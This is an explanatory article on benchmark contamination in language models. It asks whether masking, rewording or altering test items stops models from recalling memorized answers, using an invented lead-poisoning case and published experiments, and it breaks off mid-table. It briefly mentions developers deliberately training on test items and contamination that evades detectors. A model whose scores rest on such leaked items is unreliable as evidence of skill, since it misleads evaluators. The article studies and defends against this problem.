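# Does removing surface identifiers stop language models from recognizing memorized test items?

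## Memorized test items, surface identifiers and recognition

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, called its training data. Researchers measure what a model can do by giving it test items, such as exam questions, programming problems, patient descriptions or transcripts of company earnings calls. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule. Many items come from published material, and developers collect much of their training data from the public web, so a model may have been trained on an item or its answer before the test. Contamination means that a model's training data contains a test item, its answer, or material that reveals the answer. A high score on a contaminated test may reflect skill, memory or both, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

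Before giving a text to a model, researchers often remove or disguise its surface identifiers, which are the names, dates, places, numbers and distinctive phrases that tie it to its published source. They do this so that the model cannot tell where the text comes from and has to work out the answer. This can fail because the changed text may still trigger something the model has stored, or because the model may recall the answer even if it cannot name the source.

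### How a test item reaches the training data

In an invented example, Magnus K., a 46-year-old ferry mechanic, goes to a hospital in Bergen in March 2017 with six weeks of cramping belly pain and a right hand he cannot lift at the wrist. Blood tests show anemia and an overactive thyroid. Nineteen years earlier, a hunting accident left lead pellets in his hip joint. The doctors find a very high level of lead in his blood, diagnose lead poisoning and publish a case report on him. They explain that lead leached from the pellets into his bones for years, and that the overactive thyroid released it by speeding up the breakdown of bone. A test writer later turns the report into a question that gives the history and all the findings except the lead level, and asks for the diagnosis.

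A test question can enter a model's training data verbatim. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes: web crawls collect the files in which a benchmark's makers store it, developers fine-tune models on question collections that resemble the benchmark, and some developers deliberately include test items to raise their scores. Blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups also paraphrase the same content.

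In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training text an exact duplicate if it contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate has the same content in different words; for programming problems and logic puzzles, a training example counts if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They looked for both in the published training data of the model Olmo 3, searching all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample from pretraining, the long first stage. They found semantic duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test set drawn from programming contests. The developers had already filtered the data, but filters that look for overlapping text remove few reworded copies. The filtering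 also missed some exact duplicates, including at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a puzzle benchmark, in one later-stage dataset. The developers have since fixed that error.

Some semantic duplicates of benchmark items do not come from the benchmark. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the matching training text is a documented Python function that does exactly this. Many programmers have written such a function, so a simple exercise may be contaminated even if the benchmark never leaked into the training data.

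The Bergen report is also on the web, so a model can learn the answer from it even if no one ever posts the question. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) calls this derivative contamination, meaning exposure that keeping the benchmark secret would not have prevented. Contamination is direct when secrecy would have prevented it, as when the question itself reaches the training data, even as a paraphrase or translation. The paper gives the example of a private clinical genomics benchmark built from published case reports. It describes this benchmark as "contaminated upon creation", although the test never leaked.

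The same taxonomy has two further types of contamination that arise in training. Temporal contamination occurs when the training data include a later event that settled the question. For example, a test item may require the model to identify the gene that causes a disease using only evidence from before the discovery, when the training data already describe the discovery. Contamination is distributional when the items are new but their pattern is familiar. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) defines domain-level contamination similarly and gives the example of a model trained on one random half of a benchmark and tested on the other.

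Derivative contamination gets little attention in practice. Angulo and colleagues had outside coders review 38 documents (developers' reports on their own models, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations). Only 11% of the documents mentioned the problem, and none fully described a control for it.

How broadly to define contamination is partly a choice. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) defines it as any leak of information that signals the correct label for at least one test example. This includes a different but correct summary of the same book, or a multiple-choice version of an open question. It excludes practice on other examples of the task and, generally, test questions that leak without their answers. Other researchers include those questions. The broader definition makes sense for studying recognition, since a memorized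 question can help a model identify a text even without its answer.

Angulo and colleagues consider earlier access contamination when it lets the model reach the score without using the ability the test is supposed to measure. Having read the report is therefore a legitimate way to get the Bergen question right if the question tests knowledge of the medical literature, but not if it tests diagnostic reasoning.

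Another defense is to use cases first published after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain nothing, or almost nothing. Such cases should be new to the model, but outsiders cannot check the cutoff a developer states. A stated cutoff also generally describes only pretraining, as Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, and developers continue training a model afterward. Desai and colleagues regard only text published after a model's release as completely safe. The gap between cutoff and release can be months long. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has a stated cutoff of June 2026 and came out in November, so a case report from August 2026 would fall in between. A conference abstract on a patient can also appear before the first journal publication.

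### What it means to recognize a text

The word "recognize" covers several abilities. Verbatim recall is reproducing a training text word for word, as when a model given the first half of the Bergen report continues with the second half as printed. Source identification is naming the document, company, case or benchmark that a text comes from. Answer recall is giving the stored answer to an item, here "lead poisoning", whether or not the model can recite or name the report. Answer recall is what inflates a test score, and it is the hardest of the three to observe because a recalled answer looks just like a reasoned one.

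A model can recite a text and still fail to answer questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with one biography each and the facts always in the same order. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models had memorized the biographies, but their accuracy on the new questions was close to zero, and larger models and longer training did not fix this. Accuracy improved greatly when each person had several biographies in different wordings, or when the sentences were shuffled. It also reached 86.6% with single biographies when the questions about the first half were included in the original training instead of added afterward. The near-zero result therefore comes from an extreme setting, in which each fact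 appeared in only one text and the models saw no questions until fine-tuning.

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern, answers without recitation, in *FictionalQA*. They generated news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries about events that never happened and mixed them into ordinary web text at a rate of 5%. To measure verbatim recall, they showed a model the beginning of a document and checked whether it produced the last 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly. To measure learning, they asked multiple-choice questions about the events. Accuracy on the questions rose early in training, well before the strongest models could complete all the documents. Bare lists of the same facts, which the models memorized almost at once, improved the answers least. Accuracy also rose, slightly less, on questions about events that the training documents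 left out, so some of the gain must come from familiarity with the style of the invented material rather than stored facts.

A model that answers questions correctly can't necessarily identify the sources either. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 questions based on scientific papers and had it cite the paper behind each answer. It scored 93.0 out of 100 for the answers and 0.0 for the citations. However, GPT-4.1 also graded the answers, and the citation scoring accepted only one title per question, even where another paper might have supported the answer. The model may also have drawn on general scientific knowledge rather than the paper in question. Even so, if a researcher asks a model which case report the Bergen question comes from and gets no answer, the researcher has learned very little about whether the model remembers the diagnosis.

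Source identification also depends on how much of the text the model sees. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues repeatedly trained a smaller model on invented documents with the title at the end of each. The model gave the right title 74.6% of the time when shown a whole document, 10.6% when shown only part of one, and 6.0% when shown a question and its own answer. Test items are usually short extracts or digests of their sources, so they fall nearer the bottom of that range.

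A model can also identify the source of a text it was not trained on. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, without web access or a list of candidates, and it named the reviewer of 55% of them. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public. The model's familiarity with a reviewer's other writing predicted its success. Naming an author differs slightly from naming a document, but in both cases a correct guess at the source does not prove that the text was in the training data.

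Wording is only part of what identifies a paper's author. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that models given only the title and abstract of a paper ranked its possible authors more accurately than human researchers did. It attributes this to the choice of problem and method, which stays the same when the text is rephrased.

### From masking to altering

Researchers can change an item to different degrees. Masking replaces surface identifiers with placeholders and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Rewording and translation change the wording or the language but keep the meaning and the correct answer the same. Altering changes numbers or conditions so that the correct answer changes.

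| Change | What it removes | What it leaves | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | The names, dates, places and numbers someone has picked out | All other wording, the order of the facts, the facts themselves | Same |
| Rewording | Distinctive phrases and sentence structure | The facts and how they relate; names and dates too, unless the researcher also masks them | Same |
| Translation | Nearly all the original wording | The facts, usually their order, and most names and numbers | Same |
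| Altering | The match between the item and its stored answer | Most of the text and the general pattern of the problem | Different |

How well masking works depends on which details are masked. Software that finds names catches the details that identify a person directly. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) points out that it misses indirect identifiers, because whether a detail identifies someone depends on the context and on the other records in the collection. For clinical notes, *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) gives occupation, geography, family relationships and a patient's history over time as examples. The occupation "ferry mechanic" could identify a patient with lead poisoning if the literature describes only one such case.

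Suppose the researcher is thorough and removes the occupation too, along with the name, age, city, hospital and every date. The question now describes a man with belly pain, a dropped wrist, anemia, an overactive thyroid and an old gunshot injury to the hip. Imagine a library of one million case reports in which one in 500 mentions a dropped wrist, one in 50 anemia, one in 100 an overactive thyroid and one in 1,000 an old gunshot injury. If these findings occurred independently, the expected number of reports containing all four would be

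1,000,000 ÷ (500 × 50 × 100 × 1,000) = 0.0004.

Anemia and a dropped wrist don't occur independently, since lead poisoning causes both. But even if that link made the combination a hundred times more common, the expected number of matching reports would still be only 0.04. So the Bergen report is almost certainly the only match in the library, and the question identifies it as surely as the patient's name would.

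The same is true of hospital records. US privacy rules allow hospitals to share records after removing eighteen kinds of detail, from names to the dates of visits. *Enabling Genomic-Phenomic Association Discovery without Sacrificing Anonymity* reports that many of these records still have a unique combination of diagnosis codes. In its example, the codes for two common conditions, high blood pressure and an irregular heartbeat, are enough to single out one patient in a small table and reveal that she also has lupus.

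A unique combination makes recognition possible but does not guarantee it, because the model must also have stored that combination in a form the question can trigger. Models can recognize at least some kinds of text this way, since they can identify companies from masked earnings calls.

The findings that make the Bergen case unique are also the ones a doctor needs to solve it. Masking the hip injury and the thyroid finding as well would make the question both less recognizable and harder, so a lower score could mean either that the model no longer recognizes the case or that it lacks the evidence to solve it.

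Rewording a test item does not change the combination of findings it describes. "Cannot extend the wrist" can replace "wrist drop", "low hemoglobin" can replace "anemia", and a translation into Norwegian changes every word, but the findings still describe the same man. Rewording works against recognition based on memorized phrases, but there is no obvious reason it would work against recognition based on a memorized link between a set of findings and a diagnosis.

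Altering a question changes its correct answer, so a memorized answer becomes wrong. The researcher might drop the gunshot injury and add a normal blood lead level and a high level of porphobilinogen in the urine. The correct diagnosis is now acute intermittent porphyria, an inherited disorder that can also cause belly pain and weakness in the hands. A model that still answers "lead poisoning" may be repeating what it stored, or it may have read carelessly. A model that gets the altered question right has shown that it can solve that question, but it may still have answered the original from memory.

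### Two directions of testing

Experiments on rewording take two forms that are easy to confuse. Some train a model on the original item and test it on a reworded version. These help answer whether rewording the Bergen question would stop a model that has read it from recalling the answer. Others train a model on reworded copies and test it on the original wording. These help answer whether retellings still inflate the score after a developer has deleted every exact duplicate from the training data.

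*Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models* (2024) reports an early test on models that answer questions about scanned documents. The researchers removed the answer from the image and paraphrased the question used in training. The number of answers they could recover fell sharply, but some models still gave people's names and ticket serial numbers.

Training on reworded copies can have the opposite effect, because variety helps a model learn. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), ordinary fine-tuning on recent events made Llama 2's answers about them worse, while adding paraphrases of the material improved them. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's work with biographies, where the model could only recite a text until it was trained on several wordings of the same facts, after which it could answer questions about them.

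A large gain from training on reworded copies doesn't show that a model trained on a single copy of the original would recognize a reworded test item. Rewording may also not protect a well-known item, even if a model trained on one copy fails the reworded version, because commercial models have usually been trained on both the original text and years of summaries, lecture notes and forum threads about it. Experiments that plant a single copy in the training data probably understate how well commercial models remember such an item.

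## Models trained on the original item and tested on a reworded one

Researchers who plant test items in a model's training data know which items it trained on, so they can reword those items and measure how much of the model's advantage remains. A fair comparison also needs a clean model, one that never trained on the items, because rewording may make a question easier or harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

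### Small models trained from scratch

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The test set consists of 5,000 competition math problems with worked solutions. Each copy replaced an equal amount of web text, so the total amount of training stayed the same. For the largest model, one copy was about 0.02% of the training data and 3,162 copies were nearly two-thirds.

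The models wrote out a solution to each problem, and a program checked the final answer. Up to 10 copies in the training data hardly changed the scores on the original problems. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies and reached the ceiling at the highest counts.

Schaeffer and colleagues then reworded the problems, keeping the numbers and the logic. At every level of contamination, the largest model got between 0.00% and 0.04% of these right, or at most two problems in 5,000. Training on 3,162 copies of the original problems gave no better result than training on none. When they instead changed the numbers, the largest model scored 0.00% at every level. Smaller models showed the same pattern.

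So rewording removed all the benefit of contamination, even in a model that could produce correct solutions to almost all the original problems. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the benefit came almost entirely from verbatim recall. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's results for biographies that models had seen in only one wording.

However, the clean models also scored about zero, so the result cannot show whether a partial memory would help a more capable model. A model that knows some algebra might remember which substitution to make, or that the answer is 12, and work out the rest. Models this small cannot do competition math at all, so they could not use a partial memory in this way.

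Counting correct answers can also miss weak memories. The researchers therefore measured loss, or how badly a model predicts a text, on the reference solutions. They estimated the lowest loss that unlimited training on clean text could reach. Training on a single copy of the test set took almost all the models below that level on the original problems, but barely changed their scores. A similar trace of memorization might survive rewording even if the model never answers correctly.

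### Recall that breaks under random sampling

A second sign that this memory is fragile is that scores fall at high sampling temperatures. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely next token, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely ones more often. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell quickly. Going from 0 to 1 cut the scores of models trained on 1,000 copies by a factor of up to 40, but cut those of models trained on 10 or fewer copies by a factor of only about 2.

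Accuracy falls most on problems with long solutions because a model that is reciting can make a mistake at every token. If it has a 99% chance of continuing correctly at each token, it recites 100 tokens without a mistake 37% of the time and 400 tokens only 2% of the time. For the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy by about 45% on problems with solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% on those with 400-token solutions.

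In practice the chance of a slip changes along the way, since each correct token gives the model more context for the next. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the average loss at token *t* as E + A·t^(−α). E is a part that never goes away, A sets the size of the part that shrinks, and α sets how quickly it shrinks. The chance of reciting a solution of T tokens is then roughly

exp[−E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)].

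If E is clearly above zero, this chance falls exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is below 1, it falls more slowly but still approaches zero. If E is close to zero and α is above 1, it levels off above zero, so the model can recite even very long solutions. Sampling at temperature τ changes α to about α/τ. A model with an α of 0.8 therefore has an effective α of 1.6 at temperature 0.5, where its recitation is stable, and 0.8 at temperature 1, where it fails to recite long solutions.

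This fragility probably matters much less for short answers. "Lead poisoning" is only a few tokens long, so a model that has memorized the diagnosis in the Bergen case has few chances to generate a wrong token. Raising the temperature would be a poor test of whether the model has memorized it.

Later training can also weaken a model's memory of test items. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained contaminated models further on fresh web text, the advantage from contamination shrank. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems reduced the loss on the test set for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of it, but increased the loss for models that had seen more. The researchers suspect the heavily contaminated models were forgetting the test solutions faster than they were learning mathematics.

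But the effect of memorization can return after it has faded. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit (2026) added five copies of two test sets to the training data of models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. The test sets were MBPP, which contains short Python exercises, and GSM8K, which contains grade-school math word problems. The gain from this contamination faded as the models continued training on clean text. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, each revived it, although neither stage used the test items.

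After fine-tuning, the gain appeared only on the two leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, it also appeared on GSMPlus, a set of variations on GSM8K, and on HumanEval, another set of programming exercises. Part of this gain may be real skill, and Kocyigit suggests that reinforcement learning can reduce the overestimation that contamination causes. But developers now use reinforcement learning on all leading models, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not use it on theirs, so tests on models fresh from pretraining may understate how far contamination's effects spread.

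### Larger models that can solve some of the problems

Models with several billion parameters can solve some test problems they have not seen, so they can combine a partial memory of an item with their ability to solve it. In an early experiment for *Inference-Time Decontamination*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on half of the GSM8K test set and half of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They used the other half of each test to measure how well the same model did on questions it had not seen.

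They then had GPT-4 rewrite the leaked questions up to three times. In one version, it rewrote only the questions that a detector flagged as seen, and in the other it rewrote all of them. For MMLU, it used synonyms and kept the key terms and numbers. For GSM8K, it invented a new story for each problem, such as one about candies instead of eggs, but kept every number and calculation.

| Questions (accuracy, %) | GSM8K | MMLU |
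|---|---|---|
| Leaked, original wording | 40.1 | 87.5 |
| Leaked, flagged questions rewritten | 30.9 | 70.9 |
| Leaked, all questions rewritten | 28.8 | 61.3 |
| Not leaked, original wording | 18.6 | 53.6 |

Zhu and colleagues report that the method with the detector reduced inflated accuracy by a relative 22.9% on GSM8K (9.2 percentage points) and 19.0% on MMLU. On GSM8K, accuracy was 21.5 points higher on leaked questions than on the others before rewriting and 10.2 points higher after GPT-4 had rewritten every question, so nearly half the advantage remained. On MMLU, the advantage fell from 33.9 points to 7.7, so a little under a quarter remained.

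The rewriting does not seem to have made the questions much easier. The original Llama 2, trained without the planted items, scored 12.6% on GSM8K before rewriting and 13.3% after, and its MMLU score fell from 45.7% to 44.0%. The unchanged numbers may have helped the contaminated model recognize the GSM8K problems, but Schaeffer and colleagues also kept the numbers when they reworded MATH, and their models did not benefit from them.

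Comparing a model's results on original and paraphrased versions of the same items can understate contamination, because it misses any benefit that carries over to the paraphrase. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) uses this method, and its test data include 74 versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned under known conditions. In Zhu and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, the method would have detected 11.3 points of the 21.5-point advantage.

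Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, ran a much broader experiment, with ten models of 3 to 34 billion parameters, five benchmarks and 20 ways of changing a benchmark. They first used three detectors to exclude models that seemed to have been trained on the benchmarks already. They then contaminated the remaining models either mildly (one pass over the benchmark mixed with 20,000 ordinary training examples) or intensively (three passes over the benchmark alone).

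They scored each change on fidelity and resistance. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same mark, right or wrong, before and after the change. It is low if the new version tests something different. Resistance is the share of changed questions on which a model gets the same mark before and after contamination. A perfect method would score 1 on both. The table shows some of their results for mild contamination, averaged over the ten models. RepliQA is a benchmark of questions about invented people and events.

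| Change to the test | Fidelity, MMLU | Resistance, MMLU | Resistance, GSM8K | Resistance, RepliQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.748 | 0.709 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.748 | 0.773 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.744 | 0.966 |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 0.836 | 0.899 | 0.768 | 0.801 |
| MPA (several changes combined) | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.871 |

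Contamination changed the marks on 11.8% of the original MMLU questions and 11.2% of those reworded with synonyms, so the synonyms barely reduced its effect. The heaviest rewording lowered the share only to about 10%. Translation also made no difference on MMLU and GSM8K, but it removed most of the effect on RepliQA. None of the 16 methods that kept the meaning was significantly better than using the unchanged test on every benchmark.

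Resistance counts every change in a model's marks, including changes that come from general practice with the test format. Zhu and colleagues held back half of each test to measure the effect of such practice. Sun and colleagues did not, but their results for new questions offer a rough check. Another language model wrote these simple factual questions based on the MMLU items, and contamination changed the marks on only about 3% of them. Most of the change on the reworded questions therefore probably came from exposure to the items themselves, unless the new questions were so easy that the models' answers would rarely have changed anyway.

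These new questions had a fidelity of only 0.655, so they were no longer the same test. Heavy rewording can also damage a question by accident. In one case, it turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the benchmark's answer wrong.

### How average scores hide errors

Many studies call a rewritten test successful if it brings a contaminated model's average score back to that of a clean model. The averages can match even if the two models' scores differ on every question. Suppose a test has four questions and each model answers every question many times. The table gives the share of correct answers to each question.

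| Question | Clean model, original test | Contaminated model, rewritten test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Rewriting made the first two questions harder, while memory still inflates the scores on the last two. These errors cancel, so the average score looks perfectly restored. A researcher can prevent this by averaging the absolute errors, which gives 0.4.

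*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to handle clean models that fail most questions. Compared with such a model, a contaminated model can look well restored simply by failing every question. Suppose a clean model always solves 10 questions out of 100 and never solves the other 90. A model that fails all 100 differs from it by an average of only 0.1 per question. The paper's measure, SA-PPG, groups the questions by how often the clean model solves them, averages the differences within each group, and then averages across the groups. In this example, the groups have differences of 1 and 0, so the result is 0.5.

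They used it to check methods that suppress memorized answers as a model writes, without changing the test. Their main example is a version of Llama 2 trained on 660 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. By average score, an earlier method called LNE-blocking seemed to work almost perfectly, reducing the gap to the clean model from 0.32 to 0.02. On SA-PPG, the gap fell only from 0.33 to 0.29. The method left too much inflation on some questions and suppressed correct answers on others, and these errors nearly canceled in the average.

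Hou and colleagues also propose a method called RailCap. The model first writes its most likely answer to a question, then samples other answers. When the last four tokens of a sampled answer match part of the first answer, RailCap lowers the probability of the next matching token to that of the second most likely token. This makes it easier for the model to depart from a memorized sequence. RailCap had the lowest SA-PPG in all six of the researchers' comparisons. In the Llama 2 example, however, it still left an average difference of 0.16 per question without the grouping, compared with only about 0.04 between two batches of answers from the same clean model.

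Their data also show that random sampling does not always remove the benefit of contamination in a larger model. At a temperature of 0.7, the clean Llama 2 solved about 22% of the GSM8K questions on average, and the contaminated one solved about 54%. The contaminated model had trained on the leaked questions five times, right before the test.

Hou and colleagues tested every model on the original questions, so these experiments do not show how well rewording works. But the same objection applies to any study of rewording that compares only averages. It matters especially when researchers want to know which questions a model remembers.

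### Rewording that leaves an identifier in place

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) also compared results question by question, using 2,048 invented programming tasks. In each task, the model must choose one missing value from four options. The only clue to the correct choice is a made-up code in the task, called a key, so a model that has not learned what the key stands for can only guess.

Singh used two models, Mistral 7B and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. For each type of task, he trained two versions of each model, one on the answers to half the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. He could then compare, on every task, a version that had seen the answer with one that had not. On tasks whose answers they had not seen, the models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing.

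Training on the answer raised accuracy almost as much on a paraphrase (6.28 points on average) as on the original wording (6.33 points). The gain was still 4.05 points when Singh also renamed the database columns or data fields.

But the key stayed the same in every version, as if someone had reworded the Bergen report and left in the name Magnus K. The experiment shows that a model can connect an identifier to an answer in a new wording, but not what happens when the identifier is removed. The training also included direct questions about which value belonged to each key, so the models were trained to retrieve the answers in more than one format. The size of the gain also depends partly on Singh's settings, because he applied the trained changes to the models at less than half strength.

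### The missing experiment at frontier scale

Rewording the test items removed the whole benefit of training on the originals in models with up to 344 million parameters, but some of it remained in models with 7 billion or more. Size may be part of the reason, since larger models gain more from the same number of copies, but the experiments also differ in other ways. The small models could not solve the problems on their own, had to write long solutions, and were trained on the test items during pretraining. The larger models already had some skill, often needed to give only a short answer, and were trained on the items shortly before the test.

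None of these experiments used a frontier model, and the largest model had 34 billion parameters. Fine-tuning a model on a test just before giving it the test may also poorly reflect how a commercial model is trained on a case report. The report perhaps appears a few times among trillions of tokens, long before the model's final training.

A developer could fill this gap without training a second large model. It could collect several thousand unpublished problems, including patient cases with short answers, and add a random half to its next model's training data. Some would appear once and others many times, with or without retellings. After the usual later training, the developer would test the model on both halves in their original, masked, reworded and altered forms. The half left out of training would take the place of a clean model, and the extra documents would add almost nothing to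 training costs.

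## Models trained on reworded copies and tested on the original

A developer who deletes every copy of the Bergen report from the training data may still leave in a conference abstract, a toxicology textbook and lecture slides that describe the same patient. These texts may not share a full sentence with the report, but they all connect old lead pellets and an overactive thyroid with lead poisoning.

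Researchers train models on reworded copies of test items and then test them on the originals. Scores usually rise, but it is hard to tell whether this is because the model remembers the items or because it has practiced similar ones.

### Early experiments with reworded benchmarks

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, used a strong language model to reword the items in three benchmarks. They trained versions of Llama 2 and its programming variant CodeLlama on the reworded items and tested them on the originals. For comparison, they also trained models on the original test items, which brought every score to 100%. The table shows results for the 13-billion-parameter models, and its last column gives the gain from training on reworded items as a share of the gain from training on the originals.

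| Test and training material | Before (%) | After (%) | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, reworded | 54.8 | 85.9 | 69% |
| GSM8K, reworded | 28.7 | 95.3 | 93% |
| HumanEval, rewritten in Python | 36.0 | 81.1 | 70% |
| HumanEval, translated into the language C | 36.0 | 48.2 | 19% |

These gains put a small model level with GPT-4, then the leading model. But training included 16 passes over the reworded MMLU questions, and the rewording was light. In one GSM8K problem, a woman named Janet sells her ducks' eggs at a farmers' market. The reworded version changes the verbs and sentence structure but keeps Janet, the ducks, the market and every number. A model could recognize the original from these surface identifiers alone.

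On MMLU, seeing the original answer options in training probably helped the model recall which one was correct. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 89.9% when Yang and colleagues reworded only the questions in the training copies, compared with 85.9% when they reworded the options too. It scored 93.7% when they translated only the questions into Chinese, but 80.9% when they also translated the options.

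Yang and colleagues did not hold back any items, so general practice could explain part of the gains. Zhu and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how much. After training on half of MMLU, their 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was about 8 points more accurate on the other half than the original model. Yang and colleagues' model of the same size gained 37 points after training on fully reworded questions. The training differed, but practice alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

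The effect also appears in models that answer questions about images. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports that training on paraphrased questions inflated scores on the original benchmarks. The researchers had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each question and used the one that shared the fewest five-word sequences with it. They paraphrased only the questions, so the images may have helped the models recognize the items.

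### Filters that look for shared wording

Developers usually check for contamination by looking for shared wording. A typical filter flags a training text that shares 13 consecutive words with a test item. Two descriptions of the Bergen patient can agree on every finding without sharing 13 words in a row.

Yang and colleagues tested several filters on pairs of MMLU questions, using a score that penalizes both missed copies and false alarms. A perfect filter scores 1. A filter that checked for ten shared words scored 0 on all the reworded and translated questions, partly because the researchers had reworded each item until an overlap check no longer flagged it.

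Another filter compared texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It caught many reworded questions, but no single cutoff worked for every subject, because two different abstract algebra questions can have more similar embeddings than a sociology question and its paraphrase. The best filter used embeddings to find the closest candidates and then had GPT-4 judge whether each was a reworded copy. It scored at least 0.94 on both reworded and translated questions.

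This filter also found reworded test items in real training data. Samples from three large collections contained copies of between 8.5% and 18.9% of the HumanEval problems. CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises written by an OpenAI model, contained copies of 12.8%. A developer who trains on another model's output can therefore introduce test content without using a benchmark file.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested filters on semantic duplicates they found in Olmo 3's training data. They reproduced the filtering methods described for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3, and added some standard alternatives. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs or 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. Combined, the methods removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively.

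Examining the model instead of its training data does not solve the problem either. *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues, 2024) found that existing detectors missed reworded training data even when it had raised a model's scores.

Some developers now use better filters. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes one that shortlists similar texts and has a language model judge each pair, much as Yang and colleagues proposed. In tests with planted contamination, the judge caught 87.5% of the contaminated samples in one set and 79.1% in another, with one false alarm. But the filter compares test questions with the problem statements in training samples. It is not designed to catch a journal article that someone later turns into a question, so the Bergen report would probably pass.

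### What counts as a duplicate in Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues found their duplicates with a similar two-step search of about 260 gigabytes of text. They first used embeddings to select close matches for each test item from each of five training datasets, taking either the 100 closest texts or a random 100 from the closest 0.1%. One language model then judged each pair of training text and test item, and a stronger one rechecked the pairs it had flagged. They found duplicates for 76% of CodeForces problems and all MBPP problems.

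They consider these figures lower bounds because they searched only 1% of the pretraining data and the first judge missed some true duplicates. For example, it rejected 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem.

However, a search this wide can also produce a high total from rare false matches. If the judges wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated pairs, independently of one another, 100 unrelated candidates would produce at least one false match for 63% of test items. The researchers checked their first judge against 190 hand-labeled pairs, which is too few to rule out an error rate that low. Counting only the closest text to each test item reduces this problem. By that count, about 90% of MBPP problems and 28% of CodeForces problems have a duplicate, so the MBPP result is much more secure.

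Most of these duplicates are not retellings of the test item. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 2,350 pairs by type.

| Relation of the training text to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Translation into another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| More general problem that includes the test item | 8.0% | 22.6% |
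| Different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |
| Opposite problem with essentially the same solution | 1.6% | 4.1% |

In one pair, the test problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The training text asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The same short algorithm solves both, but someone who knew the training problem would not say they had seen the test problem before. A medical equivalent would be a report on another patient with lead poisoning from an old bullet, which might help a model diagnose the Bergen patient without recognizing him.

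### Remembering an item or learning its type

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on copies of half of a benchmark and tested it on the original items from both halves. If the model has memorized particular items, its score should rise more on the half it was trained on. If it has learned to solve that type of problem, its score should rise on both halves.

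The researchers used MBPP, ZebraLogic and MuSR. MuSR is a set of murder mysteries in which the model must decide which of two suspects is guilty. A program had generated each MuSR story from a tree of facts and clues, so the researchers could produce new stories from the same tree or change clues that did not affect the answer. For the results in the next table, another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the worked solutions for training.

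| Training material (accuracy, %) | Before | Half used in training | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact duplicates | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 |
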